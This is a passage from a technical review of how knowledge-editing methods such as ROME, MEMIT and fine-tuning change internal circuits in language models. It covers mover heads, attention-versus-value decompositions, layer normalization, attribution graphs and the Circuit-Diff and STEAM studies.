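The new answer passes through attention heads under both hypotheses, so the comparison must check whether these are the heads that normally retrieve answers for this relation. For the Eiffel Tower edit, those are the heads that retrieve "Rome" for the Colosseum. The ablation test also needs controls. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads should leave the edit in place, and removing the mover heads should not destroy the model's ability to answer.

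An edit can pass both of those tests and still produce a signal large enough to override the rest of the circuit. In the earlier additive example, mover heads and relation heads each add 2 to the answers they promote. Suppose the edit makes the mover heads add 6 to "Rome". When the question is about the tower's architect, the architect's name gets 2 + 2 = 4 and "Rome" gets 6, so the model answers "Rome". The usual heads carry this answer, and ablating them removes it, but the relation in the question no longer affects which answer the model gives. Researchers can detect this by comparing the edited MLP's output at the last subject token, and each head's contribution to o*, with the values for a large set of unedited facts.

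Further questions can test through the model's behavior whether an edit uses the existing route. If it does, the model's answer about the tower's country should change from France to Italy, while its answer about the architect should stay the same. Only questions that the unedited model answers correctly count, because otherwise a wrong answer after the edit may reflect an inability the model already had.

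## Mover heads and the edited subject

Yao and colleagues made the first direct comparison of knowledge circuits before and after an edit. They used ROME and, separately, a form of fine-tuning to make GPT-2 medium (24 layers, numbered 0 to 23) complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". They then extracted circuits from the edited models and used the logit lens to interpret the components' outputs.

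A Platform Controller Hub is an Intel chip that connects a computer's processor to other devices, so this edit, unlike a CounterFact edit, supplied a true fact that the model lacked. It is an easier case because the model had no correct old answer to compete with the new one.

### One mover head, two outputs

Before the edit, the mover head L15H3 (layer 15, head 3) attended to the token "controller" in the subject's name and wrote "controller" at the final token. The model had no information about the chip's maker for the head to extract. After the ROME edit, the same head wrote "Intel". By layer 15, "Intel" was the top token in the residual stream, and its probability had risen sharply.

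Yao and colleagues describe this as a shift from copying to extracting. But the head's weights are identical in both models, so it cannot have acquired a new function and applies the same matrices to whatever it reads. It outputs part of the subject's name when the subject's position holds little else, and "Intel" when that position holds a strong signal for "Intel". Researchers may disagree about whether mover heads copy subjects or extract answers partly because they have studied subjects that the models know different amounts about.

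After any successful ROME edit, some attention head must carry "Intel" to the final token. L15H3 does this, and it already acted as a mover head on this prompt before the edit. This favors the hypothesis that the edit uses the existing route, since a head that had not been a mover head could have carried "Intel" instead. The evidence would be stronger if L15H3 also wrote "Intel" for products that the unedited model already attributes to Intel, but Yao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

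### Fine-tuning the answer into one MLP

The fine-tuning method, FT-M, trains the weights of a single MLP layer to raise the probability of the target answer, and its loss covers only the answer. When Yao and colleagues applied it to layer 0, that layer's MLP output gave "Intel" a logit above 10. "Intel" immediately became the top token in the residual stream, so no mover head had to move it from the subject.

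The two methods differ in where the change can take effect. An MLP uses the same weights at every position, so FT-M can lower its loss by making the MLP write "Intel" directly at the final token, where the model predicts the answer, whereas ROME's search cannot change the MLP's output there.

Yao and colleagues also tracked the rank of the new object across the layers of GPT-2 medium after edits at layers 6, 12 and 18. With FT-M, the new object jumped toward the top of the ranking at the edited layer. With ROME, its probability did not peak until a few layers later. Such a delay would occur if attention heads above the edit first had to move the information to the final token.

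The layer 18 edit also shows that heads other than L15H3 can carry the new object to the final token. L15H3 is below that edit, so its output is unchanged, and heads in the last five layers must carry the object instead. L15H3 can write "Intel" only if the edit is at layer 14 or lower. The route to the final token therefore depends on the edited layer, and two successful edits of the same fact could produce different circuits.

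Both methods also changed the answer to an unrelated prompt. For "Windows server is created by", the edited models tended to answer "Intel", although Microsoft makes Windows Server. In their slides, Yao and colleagues attribute such errors to mover heads for other facts selecting the edited information, and they mark L18H14, which they had classed as a relation head in the French circuit. Either the head's role depends on the prompt or the labels are approximate.

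The two methods probably cause this error in different ways. The layer 0 MLP reads the final token "by" after only one layer of attention, when the vector there contains little information about the subject. After FT-M, it is likely to write much the same thing for any sentence that ends in "created by". ROME's error more likely starts at the subject. If k is the key for "server", the edited MLP adds the fraction

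(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

of the edit's full change to the output at "server". Both subjects are computing products, so their keys may overlap. Suppose the fraction is 0.3. The "Windows server" prompt then receives 30% of the change, which could be enough to win if the full change is much larger than the original prompt needed. Yao and colleagues did not measure the overlap, and a single unrelated prompt does not show how common such errors are.

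### How much the readings support

The account of L15H3 rests mainly on one edit in a small model. Yao and colleagues report that FT-M behaves similarly in other layers and for other kinds of knowledge, but they do not give an overlap score for the circuits before and after an edit, or report whether the edit survives when L15H3 is removed. Other heads might compensate, given the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found.

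The logit lens is known to be inaccurate in early layers, which makes the layer 0 result in particular less reliable, although the edited model does give "Intel" as its final answer.

The other limitation is that the readings don't reflect the size of a component's output. Yao and colleagues normalize each output to a standard length before multiplying it by the output matrix, so doubling the output would leave the reading unchanged. A logit above 10 shows that the MLP's output points strongly toward "Intel", but not how large that output is compared with everything else in the residual stream. The readings therefore cannot test the override hypothesis's central prediction, that the edited signal is much larger than the signal for a true fact. To test this, researchers would have to divide every component's output by the same number, the scale of the full residual stream.

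Other studies supply some of the missing evidence. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, averaged over many edits and found that attention in the middle and late layers provides most of the support for the new object. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested causation in cases where an edited model returns to the old answer. Setting selected heads in later layers to zero lowered the probability of the old object and raised that of the new one. This shows that heads affect which answer the model favors, but the heads removed were ones that carried the old answer. L15H3 carries the new answer, so the matching test would be to remove it.

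### Why an unchanged head changes its output

In symbols, a head's output at the final token is

h = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and vⱼ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position. To get vⱼ, the head multiplies the normalized vector at j by its value and output weights. When an edit changes both α and v for the last subject token, the change in their product has three parts:

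Δ(αv) = αΔv + Δα·v + Δα·Δv

The value term, αΔv, is the change if the head's attention stayed the same. The pattern term, Δα·v, is the change if only the attention moved. The joint term, Δα·Δv, appears only when both the attention and the value vector change, because the head then attends more to a vector that has also become stronger.

In the invented example below, v is a single number, the amount the head would add to the score of o* if it attended only to the subject. The head starts with a good deal of attention on the subject in the first column and almost none in the second.

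| | Attends to the subject already | Barely attends to it |
|---|---|---|
| α, before → after | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.05 → 0.5 |
| v, before → after | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 |
| Value term | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pattern term | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Joint term | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Total change | 2.6 | 2.95 |

After the edit, the head contributes 3.0 in both columns. In the first, the new value alone accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 change. In the second, it accounts for less than a tenth of the change, and most of the rest requires both a new value and more attention. Measuring only the head's output after the edit would not distinguish these cases.

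L15H3 could belong to either column, because Yao and colleagues describe its output after the edit but not its attention weights. Before the edit, it attended to "controller", but ROME writes its new value at the later token "Hub", and a value there cannot reach "controller". Unless the keys of the two tokens overlap, the "Intel" that L15H3 writes must come from "Hub" or a later position. If the head gave those positions little weight before the edit, either its attention moved or the new value was large enough to matter despite the small weight.

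Moderate changes in the edited vector can shift attention substantially. A head's attention weights are a softmax of scores, one for each position. With the other scores fixed, raising the subject's weight α from 0.4 to 0.5 requires increasing its score by only 0.41, while raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 requires an increase of 2.94. Because the weights sum to 1, when the subject's weight rises, the other weights fall by the same total amount. The output "controller" can therefore fade even if nothing changes at the "controller" position.

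ROME's search for v* can use both mechanisms. Its gradients pass through the values and keys of every head above the edited layer, so the search can find directions that these heads map to "Intel" and directions that increase their attention to the subject. The loss does not require the result to resemble the vectors of other Intel products. Even when a known mover head carries the answer, it may be responding to a vector unlike any the model produces for facts learned in training.

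Meng and colleagues also tried editing the heads themselves. In GPT-2 XL, they trained the query, key and value weights of all heads in layer 33 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model completed the original prompt as intended, but not paraphrases of it. In the same comparison, the model edited with ROME described the tower as the symbol of Rome when prompted with a question about what it was. These are sample texts for one fact, but they fit the account of L15H3, in which an edit works more broadly when it changes the heads' input rather than their weights.

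### How layer normalization favors a large edit

Before each attention layer, GPT-2 normalizes the vector at each position by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and then applying a learned rescaling. This gives every vector roughly the same length, so a large edit to one vector shrinks everything else in it.

Let e be the information that the subject's position would hold without the edit, and u the vector that the edit adds. Leaving aside the mean and the learned rescaling, a head reads a fixed multiple of

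(e + u) / ‖e + u‖

If e has length 10 and u is perpendicular to it, the two parts have the following lengths after the division:

| Length of u | Length of the e part | Length of the u part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With u at 30, everything else the model has recorded about the subject reaches the heads at about a third of its usual strength. Each head therefore extracts less of this information, even though no component has erased or counteracted it. The old object is part of e, so its score can fall for this reason alone.

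Beyond a certain point, a larger edit hardly strengthens the new answer and mainly weakens the rest of the subject's information. Between lengths 30 and 100, the part from u grows by only about 5%, while the part from e shrinks by more than two-thirds. This could explain how an edit can work well on its own prompt and still damage answers to other questions about the same subject.

The same thing can happen at the final token. If mover heads copy a large vector there, the next normalization also shrinks what the relation heads have written. A strong edit could then reduce the influence of the relation in the question without changing any relation head.

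Studies of unedited models support the individual steps of this argument. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removing one last-layer head from Pythia-160m reduced the length of the residual stream by around 5%, which changes the scale at which the model reads everything else. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth, while the outputs of attention and MLP layers grow more slowly. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that layers therefore do not have an equal opportunity to influence the representation.

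This growth also limits the argument, because a vector from an early edit makes up a smaller share of the stream at the subject's position as later layers add to it. The edit should therefore benefit most from normalization in the layers just above it, and less in late layers, unless the components in between amplify its signal.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits do produce such an amplified signal. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a mean probability of 0.87, while the unedited model gave the original objects 0.045. In Llama-3.2, the figures were about 0.0002 and 0.00002. The edited answer is much more probable than an ordinary one in both models, but output probability does not measure the vector at the subject, and many small contributions from different heads could produce the same result.

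### Separating values from attention patterns

To find out how much each term contributes, researchers can run the same prompt through both models and combine the attention weights of one with the values of the other. For the head in the first column of the earlier example, the four combinations give these contributions to o*:

| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Old attention weights | 0.4 | 2.4 |
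| New attention weights | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The measured effect of attention depends on the direction of the test. Putting the old attention weights into the edited model lowers the contribution by 0.6, from 3.0 to 2.4. Putting the new weights into the unedited model raises it by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5. The 0.5 difference between these effects is the joint term, which the first test removes and the second cannot produce. A study that runs only one of the tests will overstate or understate the role of attention.

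Copying a head's whole output from one model to the other cannot separate the terms, because it replaces 3.0 with 0.4, or the reverse, in a single step.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, ran the nearest published test. After ROME edits to GPT-J, they found that some heads attended too much to the edited subject, and that the larger the shift in attention, the more likely the model was to wrongly produce the new object. They then copied the unedited model's attention weights into the edited model, ten layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the new object by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and by 89.6% on another. Restoring only the attention score for the last subject token had almost the same effect.

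The prompts in the experiment either asked about a different property of the edited subject or placed the edited statement before a question about a different subject. In both cases, the new object was the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that changed attention causes many unwanted answers, but not how much a successful edit depends on that change for the prompt it targets.

A fall in probability also overstates how much of the new object's logit comes from attention. If the other logits stay fixed, lowering that logit by about 2.9 reduces the object's probability from 50% to 5%. If the edit had raised the logit by 10, the value term would still account for about 7 of those points.

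In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed how ROME searches for v*. Across 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, they stopped gradients from passing through the attention weights, so the search could optimize what heads read but not where they attended. In about half the cases, the new object still reached a probability above 0.95. For those facts, when a question about another subject followed the edited statement, the model answered correctly 40.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% under ordinary ROME and 56.0% before editing. For the remaining facts, edit success fell from 98.4% to 71.4%.

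Many edits can therefore succeed without a search that optimizes for attracting attention. However, attention was not frozen in this test. The model computes new attention weights from the edited vector whenever it runs, so attention may still move as a side effect. The experiment's outcome was also used to define which facts are easy, so the perfect edit success in that group is not independent evidence.

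Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding a loss penalty that applies when a head's attention to the subject exceeds the highest value for any head in the same layer of the unedited model. With this penalty, ROME's edit success in GPT-J barely changed, from 99.88% to 99.76%, but the mean probability of the new object on paraphrases fell from about 77% to 54%. The excess attention seems unnecessary for most edits to succeed on their own prompts, though it makes the new answer more probable on reworded ones.

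They also tested whether the length of the edited vector predicts unwanted answers. The correlation between length and the probability of the new object was 0.01 on prompts that began with the edited statement and 0.31 on questions about other properties of the subject. The change in attention had higher correlations with that probability, 0.49 and 0.62. These results weaken any explanation based on length alone, but they do not rule out the normalization argument, because once an edit dominates the subject's position, its exact length should make little difference.

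Holmov and colleagues give attention a larger role. They think edits succeed because of excess attention in later layers, partly because a single mask over the edited weights removes this excess and reverses most edits. But removing edited weights changes the vector at the subject, which changes both the values and the attention weights, so the mask does not separate their effects either.

None of these studies reports all four combinations of old and new values with old and new attention weights on the edit prompt. If the new values produced o* with the old attention weights, the mover heads would be retrieving a new answer from the positions they already attended to. If o* appeared only when the new weights were used too, the edit would depend on changing where the heads attend as well as the values they retrieve.

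## How the new answer builds up across attention and MLP layers

Cao and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP layers and averaged the scores over many edits. This gives a more general picture than studying one head, such as L15H3, but less detail. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt after 16 demonstrations and changes no weights. They tested these methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and LLaMA2-7B, which has 32.

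### Scoring layers by log-probability

The score comes from *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023). It measures how much the log-probability of a token y changes when a component adds its output to the residual stream at the final token:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the component acts, and c is the component's output. The probabilities come from the logit lens, after the model's final normalization. Cao and colleagues computed the score in the edited and unedited models and took the difference:

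ΔC(y) = C_edited(y) − C_base(y)

A positive ΔC for o* means a layer supports the new object more than before the edit, and a negative ΔC for o means it supports the old object less.

Each component starts from the state that the previous one left, so the scores of all layers add up to the log-probability of y at the output minus its log-probability from the token embedding alone. An edit to MLP weights doesn't change the embedding, so the values of ΔC for o* add up to the rise in its log-probability at the output. If an edit raises P(o*) from 0.001 to 0.9, they add up to ln 900 ≈ 6.8. Every successful edit has a large positive total, and the measurement shows where in the network the increase happens.

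For each editing method, Cao and colleagues kept about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, all on facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They edited one fact at a time. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed layer 17 and MEMIT changed layers 13–17. In LLaMA2-7B, ROME changed layer 5 and MEMIT changed layers 4–8.

### Attention promotes the new object

In both models and under all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the increase in the new object's score. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs both lowered the old object's score. The MLPs added very little to the new object's score in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B, though still less than attention did.

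Cao and colleagues plot failed edits next to successful ones but do not quantify the difference. Some difference is inevitable, because a failed edit raises the new object's log-probability less, so its scores must add up to less. It would be more informative to know whether failed edits show the same pattern across layers with smaller scores, or whether attention picks up the new object and later layers then cancel it.

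All scores refer to the final token, so the low MLP scores in GPT-2 XL show only that MLPs at that token add little. Whatever the edited MLP writes at the subject counts toward the attention heads that carry it to the final token, so MLPs may still matter a lot to an edit.

The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile with earlier work. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, that layer's MLP wrote "Intel" directly, without attention carrying it. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned layer 0, in the larger GPT-2 XL, and found a profile similar to ROME's. Whether the MLP writes the new answer directly may depend on the model, the training setup or the particular fact.

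Holmov and colleagues found a similar profile for MEMIT. After edits to layers 4–8, MLP contributions in those layers hardly differed from the unedited model's, while attention contributions spiked in layers 17–22. ROME injects its signal at a single layer, with a 35-fold amplification in GPT-2 XL, whereas MEMIT makes smaller changes at each layer that compound through later attention and have a comparable effect.

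### Limits of the attribution scores

Cao and colleagues computed the scores from what each layer added while the edited model ran normally, without removing or replacing anything. A layer with a high score may therefore be one of several that could each have produced the answer alone.

The scores for the old object can also mislead, because probabilities must sum to 1. A component that strongly promotes o* lowers the probability of o even if it doesn't lower o's logit. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 1, 1, 1 and 3 to these logits lowers the third token's probability from 0.24 to 0.05. Its log-probability falls by about 1.6, although its logit rises by 1. Part of the apparent suppression of the old object may therefore be a side effect of promoting the new one, and comparing the raw logits of o would show how much.

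The order of the layers also affects the scores. Suppose the log-odds of o* against all other tokens start at −4, and two attention layers each add 6. The earlier layer raises the log-probability from −4.02 to −0.13 and scores 3.9. The later layer adds the same amount to the log-odds but scores only 0.13, because it raises the log-probability from −0.13 to almost 0. If attention has already made o* the likely answer, later MLPs will score close to zero however much they add to its log-odds, which could contribute to the low MLP scores in GPT-2 XL.

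There is some causal evidence that high-scoring components affect the model's answer. In unedited models, Yu and Ananiadou set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each prompt to zero. The mean probability of the correct answer fell from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, further than with any of the seven other methods they tried.

They also looked for neurons that affect the answer indirectly by activating others. Neurons in deep MLPs respond mainly to attention in the middle and deep layers, which in turn responds mainly to shallow and middle MLPs. An edited MLP sits at the start of this chain, so the profile that Cao and colleagues found resembles ordinary recall. However, Cao and colleagues compared each edited model only with its unedited version, which did not answer o*, so their results can't show whether the attention layers contribute more to o* than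 they would to the answer for a true fact.

### Steering attention directly

Cao and colleagues used the attribution results to design MEGA, an editing method that changes the model's activations as it runs instead of its weights. For each fact, they collected final-token activations on source and target prompts, which represent the old and new answers. They reduced these activations to 512 dimensions and fitted a linear map from the source activations to the target ones. When a prompt is close enough to the edited fact, MEGA applies the map in a chosen range of layers.

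If attention in the mid-to-late layers can carry a new answer, changing its output should be enough to make the model produce one. The table shows the percentage of 120 CounterFact edits that succeeded in GPT-2 XL, depending on which layers and activations MEGA changed.

| Layers changed | Attention output | Residual stream after attention | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
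| 15–40 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| 22–47 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 4.2 |
| 0–16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20–36 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 2.5 |
| 31–47 | 22.5 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

The attention output column best supports the attribution results. Changing attention output in 17 layers in the middle of the network worked for most facts, while changing it in the first or last 17 did not. Changing it in layer 20, 25 or 30 alone succeeded for just one fact in 120, so the contribution is spread over many layers. In LLaMA2-7B, changing attention outputs in layers 13–31 worked for 94.2% of facts, while changing MLP outputs in those layers worked for none.

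Changing the residual stream itself is a weaker test because, in the last 17 layers, the state is already close to the output and a map can set the answer directly. Such changes succeeded every time in those layers. SAKE, an earlier method that changes only the final layer's residual stream, also reached 99%.

MEGA shows that changing attention outputs can be enough to produce a new answer. Cao and colleagues applied it to models without ROME or MEMIT edits, so it does not show that those edits depend on the same layers. The failure of MLP steering is also not evidence against the role of the edited MLP, because MEGA learned its maps from activations at the final token, while a ROME edit acts at the subject.

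### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Layer averages show where support for the new object arises, but not what information the layers add. To learn that, researchers need units that are smaller than a layer and easier to interpret than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP layer, trained to give nearly the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to a recognizable theme, such as places in Paris.

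*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The activations a at layer l, and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ, are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

where xˡ is the residual stream, each layer has its own encoder matrix W_enc, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix W_dec. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

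An attribution graph describes how these features produce an answer on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the output logits, and error nodes for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder does not reconstruct. Each edge measures one node's direct effect on another. A node's influence on an answer is the combined strength of all paths from it to that answer's logit, after each node's incoming edges are scaled to sum to 1.

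Ameisen and colleagues built such a graph for an 18-layer model that completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features behind one path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' additive account, in which the subject and the relation contribute separately to the answer.

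An attribution graph can show that information moved from the subject to the final token, but not why a head attended to the subject. This is because Ameisen and colleagues hold each head's attention weights at the values they had on that prompt, which makes the effects between features linear. The limitation is especially important for edits. If an edit works partly by drawing attention to the subject, the graph will show stronger connections without explaining them.

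### Comparing 500 pairs of graphs

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared attribution graphs before and after MEMIT edits to layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. They built both graphs with the same published cross-layer transcoder, so each feature has the same identity in both. The transcoder has 426,000 features and was trained on the unedited model.

For every feature at every token position, they calculated

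δ = (a_edited − a_base) / max(a_edited, a_base)

A δ of 1 means that a feature inactive before the edit has appeared, and a δ of −1 means that an active one has disappeared. A feature whose activation falls from 4 to 3 gets −0.25. The measure ignores absolute size, so a rise from 0 to 0.001 gets a δ of 1, the same as a rise from 0 to 10.

On average across 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph were new, and 27.2% of the nodes in the unedited graph were missing from the edited one. The shared nodes make up 5.6% of the edited graph and 72.8% of the unedited graph, so if these averages describe a typical edit, the edited graph has about 13 times as many nodes as the unedited one. Most of the new nodes probably do not represent the new fact. An edit puts the model into states that are rare in the transcoder's training data, which could activate many features weakly.

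To separate larger changes from this background, Friedman and Song set a threshold at the 99th percentile of activation changes on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, where the edit should change nothing. Only 14.0% of the edited graph's nodes increased in activation by more than this threshold, and only 3.2% of the unedited graph's nodes decreased by more. Nodes that passed the threshold were two to three times as common among those with the most influence on the new object as in the whole graph.

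The threshold removes changes that also occur for other subjects, but not those that any edit would cause at its own subject. Some features appeared repeatedly after unrelated edits. One in layer 7, which had no clear meaning, was among the top features at the subject's position in 12 of 25 edits. Friedman and Song suggest that such features respond to a new value being written, not to the fact itself. Editing the same subject with a different relation and object would be a good control, because features that appear after both edits cannot be specific to either fact.

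### Testing the selected features

Friedman and Song then tested whether the selected features affect the answer. In the unedited model, they set groups of features to multiples of their recorded activations. Features that had appeared should raise the new object's score, and reversing features that had disappeared should lower the old object's score.

They measured each effect in centered logits, which are logits minus their average over the vocabulary. Across 24 edits, they compared the top 5% of their selection with an equal number of nodes chosen only for high influence on the answer.

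| Test | Threshold | Selected by change | Selected by influence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new object | None | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new object | Applied | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old object | None | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old object | Applied | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Selecting features by how they changed is clearly better for finding those that promote the new object. It has no advantage for the old object, probably because the most influential features in the unedited graph already support that object.

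These effects are larger than any in normal use. The multipliers went up to 8, and each group's result comes from its best multiplier and range of layers. Single features rarely moved the answer much. The tests therefore show that the selected features together can push the model toward o*, but they don't show that the edited model relies on them at their ordinary strength.

Friedman and Song also tried ranking nodes only by how much the distribution of their outgoing connections changed. On the 12 edits they tested, this ranking did no better than random selection. An edit seems to change which features are active more than how existing features connect, but these graphs are poorly suited to explaining changes in connections because their attention weights are frozen.

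### From Paris to Rome

For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the graphs differ along the expected path. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7–10, within the range that MEMIT edits, and then at the final token in later layers. The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15–25 and at the words "in the".

Many of these features have a clear theme. The highest-ranked disappeared feature responds to text such as "Grand Palais at Paris", and the second responds to mentions of the Louvre. The top appeared feature responds to places in Italy. Another appeared feature, at the subject's position in layer 17, promotes the word "Italy", so the vector at the tower's name now carries some information about its new location. Lower-ranked appeared features respond to Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the popes of Rome and Avignon, while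 a feature for the French Revolution disappeared.

This supports the hypothesis that edits use the existing route, since a signal could force the token "Rome" without activating features for Roman mythology. But the same pattern could arise without proper recall, because mythology features may respond to any strong representation of Rome, whatever produced it. The list also includes features with no clear link to either city, such as one that responds to a university in Glasgow.

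Edits that changed the Taj Mahal's religion from Islam to Christianity and the Pentium II's developer from Intel to Microsoft showed the same pattern. New features appeared at the last subject token in the edited layers, and the answers changed at the final token. In the Taj Mahal edit, a feature that promotes "Shah" and "Allah" disappeared, and one that promotes "Protestant" and "churches" appeared.

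### What the transcoder cannot reconstruct

A transcoder trained on the unedited model does not describe the edited model as well. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of each node's direct input comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to influential nodes.

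Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8 ≈ 0.67.

Across 20 single-fact edits, Friedman and Song found that the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on neighborhood prompts, so the loss is specific to the edited fact. For the Rome edit, the replacement score in the edited model was 0.49.

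MEMIT's choice of weights to edit explains at least part of this loss. MEMIT changes the second matrix of an MLP, but the transcoder's features are computed from the residual stream before the MLP acts. On the same prompt, the features in the lowest edited layer are therefore exactly as active as before, and the transcoder still reconstructs the old output there. Everything the edit adds at that layer goes into the error node, as does the effect of the changed weights in each higher edited layer. When researchers trace the new answer back, many paths will end at these error nodes, which lowers the replacement score.

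The graphs thus show how later layers respond to an edit, but not the content of the edit. They also describe that response using only features that the unedited model already had. Roman features in the edited graph show that the edit activates some existing knowledge, but any part of the signal unlike normal knowledge would remain hidden in the error nodes.

The replacement score barely recovered when Friedman and Song trained the transcoder further on the edited model. They used general Wikipedia text, on which a single edit has almost no effect, and training met their stopping criterion after only 100 steps. With ten edits in the same model, the score fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36.

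### Edited facts compared with known facts

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, compared edited facts with true facts that have the same answer, which neither of the other studies does. They used 1,000 CounterFact edits made with ROME. For an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to London, for example, they collected other facts whose object is London, such as the fact that the River Thames flows through London, and kept those that the unedited model recalled correctly. They then compared the residual stream at the final token of the edited prompt with the streams for these reference facts.

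Jeong and colleagues projected the vectors from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL into three dimensions and found that the edited fact followed a separate path from the middle layers onward. In a logit-lens comparison, the probability of the object rose gradually for reference facts, but for edited facts it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon leveled off. They conclude that the edit acts as a shortcut that bypasses the model's normal way of inferring an answer.

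The gradual curve may partly result from averaging. If four known facts each jumped from near 0 to near 1, one each at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22, their average would climb slowly, in four steps. ROME writes every edit at the same layer, so the jumps for edited facts are more likely to coincide and produce a steep average. The curves for individual facts would show whether edited answers really emerge more abruptly.

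Jeong and colleagues also averaged the reference vectors at each layer to get a typical representation of o*, which they call a semantic anchor. They measured the cosine similarity between this anchor and the final-token vector in GPT-J before and after the edit. Above the edited layer, the edited model's similarity to the anchor gradually declined, roughly following that of the unedited model, which still gave the old answer. The edited model therefore produces o* for the edited fact from a noticeably different internal state than for the reference facts.

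Some of that difference may come from the prompts. The anchor averages over many relations, such as rivers, landmarks and birthplaces, while the edited prompt has only one. A stricter control would match the relation too, such as a prompt about the Colosseum's location for the Rome edit.

### Moving the edit closer to known facts

The remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose, STEAM, changes the search for v*. They keep ROME's two loss terms and add a third, which is the average of

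1 − cos(hˡ, φˡ)

over layers 13–17, with a weight of 5. Here hˡ is the model's vector on the edit prompt and φˡ is the anchor. The search now has to find a value that produces o* and also makes the middle layers resemble those for known facts about o*.

With this term, the edited vectors became more similar to the anchors. The loss is designed to increase this similarity, so the increase alone does not show that the model uses the new fact more normally. Multi-hop questions provide better evidence, and Jeong and colleagues report the share answered correctly as a portability score.

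| Model | ROME | ROME with STEAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32.4 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 42.8 | 45.9 |

Edit success and paraphrase scores hardly changed. The largest gain in portability was from 41.7 to 47.4, in Llama 3 with R-ROME, a revised version of ROME. In GPT-J with PMET, which edits many facts at once, the gains were at most 2.2 points. These results suggest that the unusual internal state causes some of the failures. But more than half of the portability questions still fail, so either the alignment is too limited or most failures have other causes.

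The method also needs enough known facts about the new object. Jeong and colleagues excluded edits with fewer than 32 usable references, which left 816 of 1,031 edits for GPT-J. The method would be hard to apply when the new object is a newly founded company or a person the model has learned little about, although the need for such edits is a common reason to update a model.

### Agreement without a test of necessity

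All three studies place the change in a similar part of the network. The edit changes the subject's vector first, and support for the new answer then builds up at the final token in the middle and late layers. Attention provides most of this support, which matches the delay Yao and colleagues saw after ROME edits.

Circuit-Diff and STEAM differ on how closely this process resembles ordinary recall. The features in Circuit-Diff suggest that edits activate existing knowledge about the new object, while the vectors in STEAM suggest that edited facts remain unlike known ones. Both could be true if an edit activates the usual features for Rome along with a large signal that no known fact produces, which the transcoder would leave in its error nodes. The studies also used different models and editing methods, so the contrast may not hold within a single model.

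Testing whether an edit needs a component means putting that component's original output back into the edited model. None of the three studies did this. Cao and colleagues recorded contributions without intervening, and MEGA steers models that ROME and MEMIT have not edited. Friedman and Song changed features only in the unedited model, and Jeong and colleagues changed how the edit is made.

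## Relation heads, paraphrases and other questions about the same subject

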